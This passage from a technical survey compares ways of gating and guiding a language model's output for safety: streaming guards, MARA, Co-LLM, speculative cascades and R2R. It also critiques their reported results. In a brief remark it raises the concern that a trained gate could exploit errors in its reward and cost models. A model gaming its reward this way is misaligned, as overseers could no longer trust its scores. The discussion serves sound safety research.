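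False alarms matter most when harmful responses are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 responses are harmful and the 5% false-alarm rate applies to whole responses. A guard that catches 84% of harmful responses would flag about 17 of them and 49 safe ones, so about three-quarters of its interruptions would be unnecessary. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it would flag about 10 safe responses.

*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) reduces false alarms by stopping a response only after the guard has flagged k tokens. If the guard wrongly flags 0.1% of tokens, independently, it would stop 26% of safe 300-token responses at k = 1, 3.7% at k = 2 and 0.4% at k = 3. If it correctly flags 60% of harmful tokens, waiting for three flags instead of one delays the stop by only about three tokens on average. Real false alarms probably cluster around sensitive words, so the benefit would be smaller.

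Other developers give the guard more text before it decides. *SentGuard* (2026) checks whole sentences, on the grounds that token-level guards make unstable decisions and raise frequent false alarms when they judge fragments. *FreoStream* (2026) argues that guards block sensitive but harmless answers and miss some jailbreaks because they lack the later text. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers direct evidence that waiting helps. It reads the base model's own activations at an inserted marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and finds that harmful responses become easier to separate from harmless ones as they get longer.

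### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Waiting improves the evidence but leaves less of the response to save. The table compares the methods on both, with the settings described above.

| Method | Evidence for the decision | Text discarded | Delay to the reader | Harmful text it can remove before display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | The request and at most one token | None | Two slower tokens | None |
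| Weak-to-strong decoding | The base model's confidence in the draft | Any draft after the handover | The time to draft and check the opening | None |
| CARE | The request and all text so far | 40 tokens per rollback | 40 tokens at the start and after each rollback | The last 40 tokens |
| FASB | Activations after each token | 10 tokens per rollback | 10 tokens, if the interface hides them | The last 10 tokens |
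| Streaming guard that only stops the response | Text or activations so far | None | Almost none | None, without a buffer |

Under the planned rule, waiting is worthwhile when a later correction would still work. A hidden buffer makes later corrections work more often, because the system can return to the prefix before the bad token. It also keeps the expected waste low. If 5% of responses need one rollback, a 40-token buffer discards an average of two tokens per response, the same number that SafeDecoding guides in every response.

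Most of the computation then goes into checking harmless text. *PGuard* (2026) limits this by scoring every token with a light guard that reads the base model's hidden states, and sending only flagged text to a slower guard that reasons about it. Depending on the application, an alarm can produce a report, stop the response or steer it. A streaming guard that steers the response is a gate in the sense used for the other methods.

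Early guidance suits plainly harmful requests, since the request already contains most of the evidence. Watching the output is better suited to responses that go wrong later, such as a role-play that drifts or the hydrant answer that began with a warning. Current tests may undervalue watching. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) notes that nearly every harmful response in typical collections is harmful from its first token, so a guard can score well by judging the request and ignoring the answer. On such data, guiding the opening will look almost sufficient.

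## Gates learned from data

Most of the gates described so far compare a signal, such as entropy or a projection, with a threshold. Developers can instead train a small model to decide from the prefix whether to guide. Training normally requires examples of correct decisions, but nobody labels tokens as needing guidance. Annotators would struggle to do so because the right label depends on how good the guide is and on text the model has not yet generated.

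Researchers have used three substitutes for these labels: a reward for the finished response, the likelihood of good example text, and disagreement between two models.

### A reward for the finished response

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Token-level Accept or Reject*, train a three-layer network of about 4 million parameters to accept or reject the base model's candidate tokens. Their method, MARA, works as follows at each step:

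1. The base model ranks its most likely next tokens, keeping at most 50.
2. The network reads the base model's last hidden state for the text with the top token added, then accepts or rejects that token.
3. After a rejection, the network checks the next token in the ranking.
4. If it rejects every other candidate, the decoder takes the last one, which is the least likely.

Accepting the first candidate leaves the base model's greedy choice unchanged, so the network acts as both gate and guide. The base model's probabilities affect only the order of the candidates. In the pill example, suppose the network accepts "Yes" with probability 0.1 and "It" with probability 0.6. "Yes" then appears 10% of the time and "It" 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the time. "No" gets the remaining 36% because it is last. Value-filtered decoding would keep the three-to-one odds between "It" and "No".

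The network learns by reinforcement learning. After it has guided a whole response, a reward model scores the response for helpfulness and a cost model scores it for harm. Both models were trained on human preferences. The network receives the weighted difference between the two scores at the end of the response and a KL penalty at every token. Because later accept-or-reject decisions also affect the final score, this training approximates the planned rule, which takes guidance at later steps into account.

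The tests covered seven instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A guided response won if it scored higher than the unguided one on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and lost if it scored lower on both. Every other result was a tie. On average, wins exceeded losses by 26% of prompts on both PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, and by 34% on HarmfulQA. The gains were much larger for the Llama models than for the Mistral models.

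Counting trade-offs as ties hides most of the effect. For Mistral-7B-v0.3 on HarmfulQA, the reported totals imply this split of the 488 prompts, assuming no two responses had exactly equal scores:

| Guided response | Safer | Less safe |
|---|---|---|
| More helpful | 97 | 43 |
| Less helpful | 305 | 43 |

The reported improvement is 11%, but by far the most common result was a safer and less helpful response. That can be right for a harmful request but would be an unnecessary intervention on an ordinary one. These three test sets contain mainly safety-related prompts.

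It is also unclear how selective the network is. With one setting, 74.0% of the accepted tokens were the base model's first choice, 20.3% its second and 4.4% its third. Zhang, Yu and colleagues take this kind of pattern as evidence that the network has learned to concentrate its decisions on a few top candidates. But accepting any candidate at random 74% of the time would give similar shares of 74%, 19% and 5%. The shares therefore don't show that the network does better than random acceptance, although its higher scores do.

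The training settings may keep the network's choices close to random. They reward randomness up to an entropy of 2, but a choice between two options can't have an entropy above 0.69, so the pressure toward randomness never stops if the code follows the published formula. This could help explain why Zhu and colleagues found that a network of the same size, doing the same job, gave the two options nearly equal probability on most tokens.

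A trained network can also be used with a base model other than the one it was trained on. Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained one on Llama 3.1 8B and applied it to others. On Llama 3 8B, wins exceeded losses by 27%, 28% and 45% on the three test sets, compared with 34%, 37% and 52% for a network trained on Llama 3 8B itself. On Mistral-7B-v0.3, the margins were 14%, 5% and 6%. A network trained on Mistral-7B-v0.3 had margins of 18% to 38% on Llama 3 8B, but only 2% to 13% on Llama 3.1 8B.

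The paper doesn't specify whether the network reads hidden states from the new model or the original one. If it reads the new model's, any transfer between families is surprising, because nothing makes separately trained models represent text in the same way. If it still reads the original model's, both large models have to run.

### The likelihood of good text

Shen, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models*, need only example responses and no reward model. Their method, Co-LLM, lets a small base model call on a larger or more specialised assistant for individual tokens. It treats the choice of model as a hidden variable and gives each token of an example response the probability

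P(token) = (1 − g) · P_base(token) + g · P_assistant(token)

Here g is the gate's probability of calling the assistant. The gate is a single linear layer on the base model's last hidden state. Training adjusts the gate and the base model together to make the example responses as likely as possible, while the assistant stays fixed.

Suppose the base model gives the correct next token in a calculation a probability of 0.1, the assistant gives it 0.7, and the gate g is 0.2. The combined probability is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22. The assistant contributes 0.14 of this, or 64%. Because this share is larger than g, training raises g at similar prefixes. At g = 0.8, the token's probability would be 0.58, and its loss would fall from 1.51 to 0.54. A token to which both models give the same probability does not change g.

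To give the gate a reasonable start, Shen and colleagues first label a token 1 if it is the assistant's top choice but not the base model's, and 0 otherwise. Later training can override these labels. After training, they choose a threshold for g using 20 to 60 validation examples per task.

The table shows results with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model as the base and an untuned 70-billion-parameter one as the assistant. BioASQ consists of medical questions.

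| Rule for choosing the model | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MATH | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 11.6 | 13.5 | 2.1 | 30.8 |
| Fine-tuned base model alone | 69.3 | 34.5 | 7.6 | 33.0 |
| Random, half the tokens each | 46.3 | 17.0 | 6.1 | 14.3 |
| Whichever model is more confident | 64.1 | 38.0 | 8.1 | 35.6 |
| Gate trained on the fixed starting labels | 56.7 | 40.0 | 12.3 | 33.7 |
| Co-LLM | 71.9 | 45.0 | 15.1 | 36.5 |

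Co-LLM did best on all four tasks and improved on the base model by calling an assistant that was much worse on its own. But the comparison with random choice is unfair because Co-LLM used the assistant for only about 10% of tokens on AlpacaEval and GSM8K. The result for fixed labels is also misleading because the threshold search for GSM8K and BioASQ produced a setting that never called the assistant, so those two scores come from the base model alone. On GSM8K, that base model scored 5.5 points higher than the one with ordinary fine-tuning. With only 200 test problems, some of Co-LLM's lead could also be due to chance.

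### Disagreement between two models

A gate that can read both models' predictions can compare them directly. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding*, make this affordable by having a small model draft several tokens, which a large model then scores in parallel. They derive the best rule for handing a token to the large model:

defer when E[small model's loss] > E[large model's loss] + α · D

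D is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is also the probability that deferring gets the drafted token rejected, which would waste the rest of the draft. The rule's penalty for deferring therefore increases with the difference between the two models' distributions.

The true losses are unknown during decoding, so the practical version estimates each model's chance of being right from its top probability. It defers to the large model when the small model's top probability is below the large model's top probability minus α · D. For the pill question, if the guide gives "No" 0.90 and the other two tokens 0.05 each, D is 0.80. At α = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.90 − 0.16 = 0.74, so the guide takes over from a base model whose top probability is 0.60. At α = 0.5, the cutoff is 0.50 and the base model's choice stands.

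Narasimhan and colleagues prove that this rule's excess loss is at most the sum of the two models' largest errors in token probability. If both models are confidently wrong, this bound is too large to be useful.

This gate is not trained, but it belongs with learned gates because its formula gives them a target to learn. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest a trained version as future work. They also compare the gate with a simple threshold. The table shows each rule's speedup over the large model when matching its quality. The two models were T5 models with 77 million and 800 million parameters, and all four rules used the same drafting procedure.

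| Rule | Translation | XSum summaries | CNN/DailyMail summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model's top probability | 1.43 | 1.04 | 1.41 |
| Difference between top probabilities | 1.79 | 1.17 | 1.75 |
| Difference with the charge for D | 1.95 | 1.17 | 1.80 |
| Large model's probability for the drafted token | 1.85 | 1.18 | 1.89 |

Using the guide's prediction clearly helped. The derived rule lost its advantage with Gemma models of 2 and 27 billion parameters, where the last rule did best on seven of eight benchmarks. That rule accepts a drafted token if the large model assigns it nearly as high a probability as its top-ranked token, regardless of the small model's confidence.

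Disagreement alone treats a harmless change of wording as a reason to intervene. Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *R2R*, remove such cases from the training labels. Their router decides when a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model should hand a token to a 32-billion-parameter one. They create the labels in four steps:

1. The large model writes a full response.
2. The small model predicts the next token at every position in that response.
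3. Where the predictions differ, the large model continues from the small model's token to the end of the sentence.
4. A third model compares this sentence with the original and judges whether the meaning has changed.

A difference such as "let us" for "let's" counts as neutral, and the small model keeps its token. Across 7.6 million tokens, 10.8% of predictions differed, but only 4.9% changed the meaning (2.8% in mathematics and 9.7% in general questions). In terms of the value function, this labelling is meant to separate pairs of good synonyms from choices that affect the outcome.

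The router has 56 million parameters and takes as input the small model's hidden state, its 100 highest logits and its selected token. The pair scored 46% on average across mathematics, coding and science benchmarks, compared with 10% for the small model alone and 50% for the large one. The large model generated 11% to 15% of the tokens. On AIME, the system ran 2.8 times as fast as the large model alone.

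The choice of training label mattered a lot. A router trained to hand over every differing token scored 40% on AIME and used the large model for 14.4% of tokens. A router trained to hand over only the tokens that changed the meaning scored 55% and used the large model for 12.4%. The difference is nine correct answers out of 60 problems.

### Learned gates and simple thresholds

The main experiments on MARA, Co-LLM and R2R do not compare these learned gates with one that thresholds the base model's uncertainty. The gains over no guidance, random choice or other training labels therefore do not show that a learned gate beats an entropy threshold.

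Fu and colleagues give some reason to expect an entropy threshold to do fairly well, since the small model's average entropy was 3.8 times as high at tokens that changed the meaning as at other tokens. But the router also gained from its other inputs, which helped it distinguish a rare technical term from a common word with the same entropy. Removing the logits lowered AIME accuracy from 55% to 47%, and removing the chosen token as well lowered it to 42%.

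In the closest comparison for alignment, Wang and colleagues found that a trained estimate of error improved steering on TruthfulQA more than entropy did. But their method steered every token, so it did not test an on-off gate. A direct test would use the same guide with a learned gate and an entropy gate, both tuned to the same intervention rate.

### Training these gates for alignment

MARA was designed for alignment, but Co-LLM, speculative cascades and R2R were designed for accuracy or speed. Using the gates from the last three for alignment would require different training targets and a guide better aligned than the base model. A larger model is often more accurate but may be no safer.

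R2R's test for a change of meaning would also need to be replaced with labels that compare how acceptable whole responses are. Two good recipes can differ in meaning without either needing guidance. A harmful plan can also begin with a harmless sentence. The continuations should come from the system that will write the rest of the response. R2R generates them with the large model, which might recover from a bad token when the small model could not.

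Likelihood has a different problem, because it gives every token's loss the same weight. Suppose calling an aligned assistant would raise the probability of the correct "No" in the pill answer from 0.1 to 0.6, reducing the loss by 1.79. Raising the probability of each of 50 stylistic tokens from 0.50 to 0.55 would reduce it by 4.77. Co-LLM's objective could therefore reward a gate more for matching the assistant's style than for correcting the advice. Giving more weight to tokens that affect safety would help, but finding those tokens is the same labelling problem as before.

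A more direct label is the measured benefit of guidance. From the same prefix, a developer could generate several responses with guidance at the next step and several without it, then score them all. The gate should predict the difference in average score, minus a penalty for using guidance. These labels would be noisy. With 16 responses of each kind and a 50% chance that each response is acceptable, the standard error of the difference is about 18 percentage points. A network could average out this noise over many similar prefixes, but the developer would have to generate a very large number of responses.

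### Prefixes outside the training data

Co-LLM's gate is trained on example responses, and R2R's router is trained on text written by the large model. During decoding, both read text that two models wrote in turns, which may contain errors absent from the training data. Suppose R2R writes an 18,400-token answer, its average length on AIME, and the small model would change the meaning at 2.8% of positions. A router that caught 99% of these would still miss about five. After the first miss, the prefix may no longer resemble the router's training data.

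R2R's accuracy on AIME was only two points below the large model's, so the pair must recover from many such misses, or the misses must often be harmless. Recovery is easier in mathematics, where a later step can expose an earlier error, than in a response that has already given dangerous advice. Shen and colleagues show a recipe that never recovered from one bad token from the untuned assistant and repeated the same ingredient pattern until the output was useless.

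Retraining on text produced with the gate switched on would reduce this mismatch. MARA's network learns from responses that its own decisions produced from the start, but it loses this advantage when a developer transfers it to a new base model, which writes different prefixes.

### Errors in the reward and new kinds of prompt

MARA's network can learn any mistake in its reward and cost models, and the evaluation would not detect it because the same two models determine the wins and losses. Checking more candidates raised the results for Llama 3.1 8B on PKU-SafeRLHF from 27% to 44%. Either real improvement or a wider search for tokens that the reward models overrate could explain this gain.

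The KL penalty is supposed to limit such exploitation. But when Zhang, Yu and colleagues varied its weight from 0.01 to 1.0, the reward and cost scores ended up similar. The penalty may have been too weak to constrain the network at any of these settings. Human ratings, or a reward model trained on different data, would be a better check.

Methods without a reward model have other sources of error. Co-LLM copies mistakes in its example responses, and R2R copies its third model's mistakes about which differences matter.

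The evidence on how well learned gates work on new prompts is mixed. MARA's network was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and did about as well on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, so it can handle harmful requests from other datasets. Those results don't show how it performs on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. R2R used one router for every benchmark, but its training data already covered mathematics, coding and general questions.

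Co-LLM needed a separately trained model and threshold for each task. The best thresholds ranged from 0.05 to 0.80, and the assistant model generated between 10% and 90% of the tokens. Developers deploying such a system would have to choose a threshold before knowing what users will ask. Calibrating the threshold on safe responses, as Einbinder and colleagues do, would not solve this problem for kinds of prompts missing from the calibration data.
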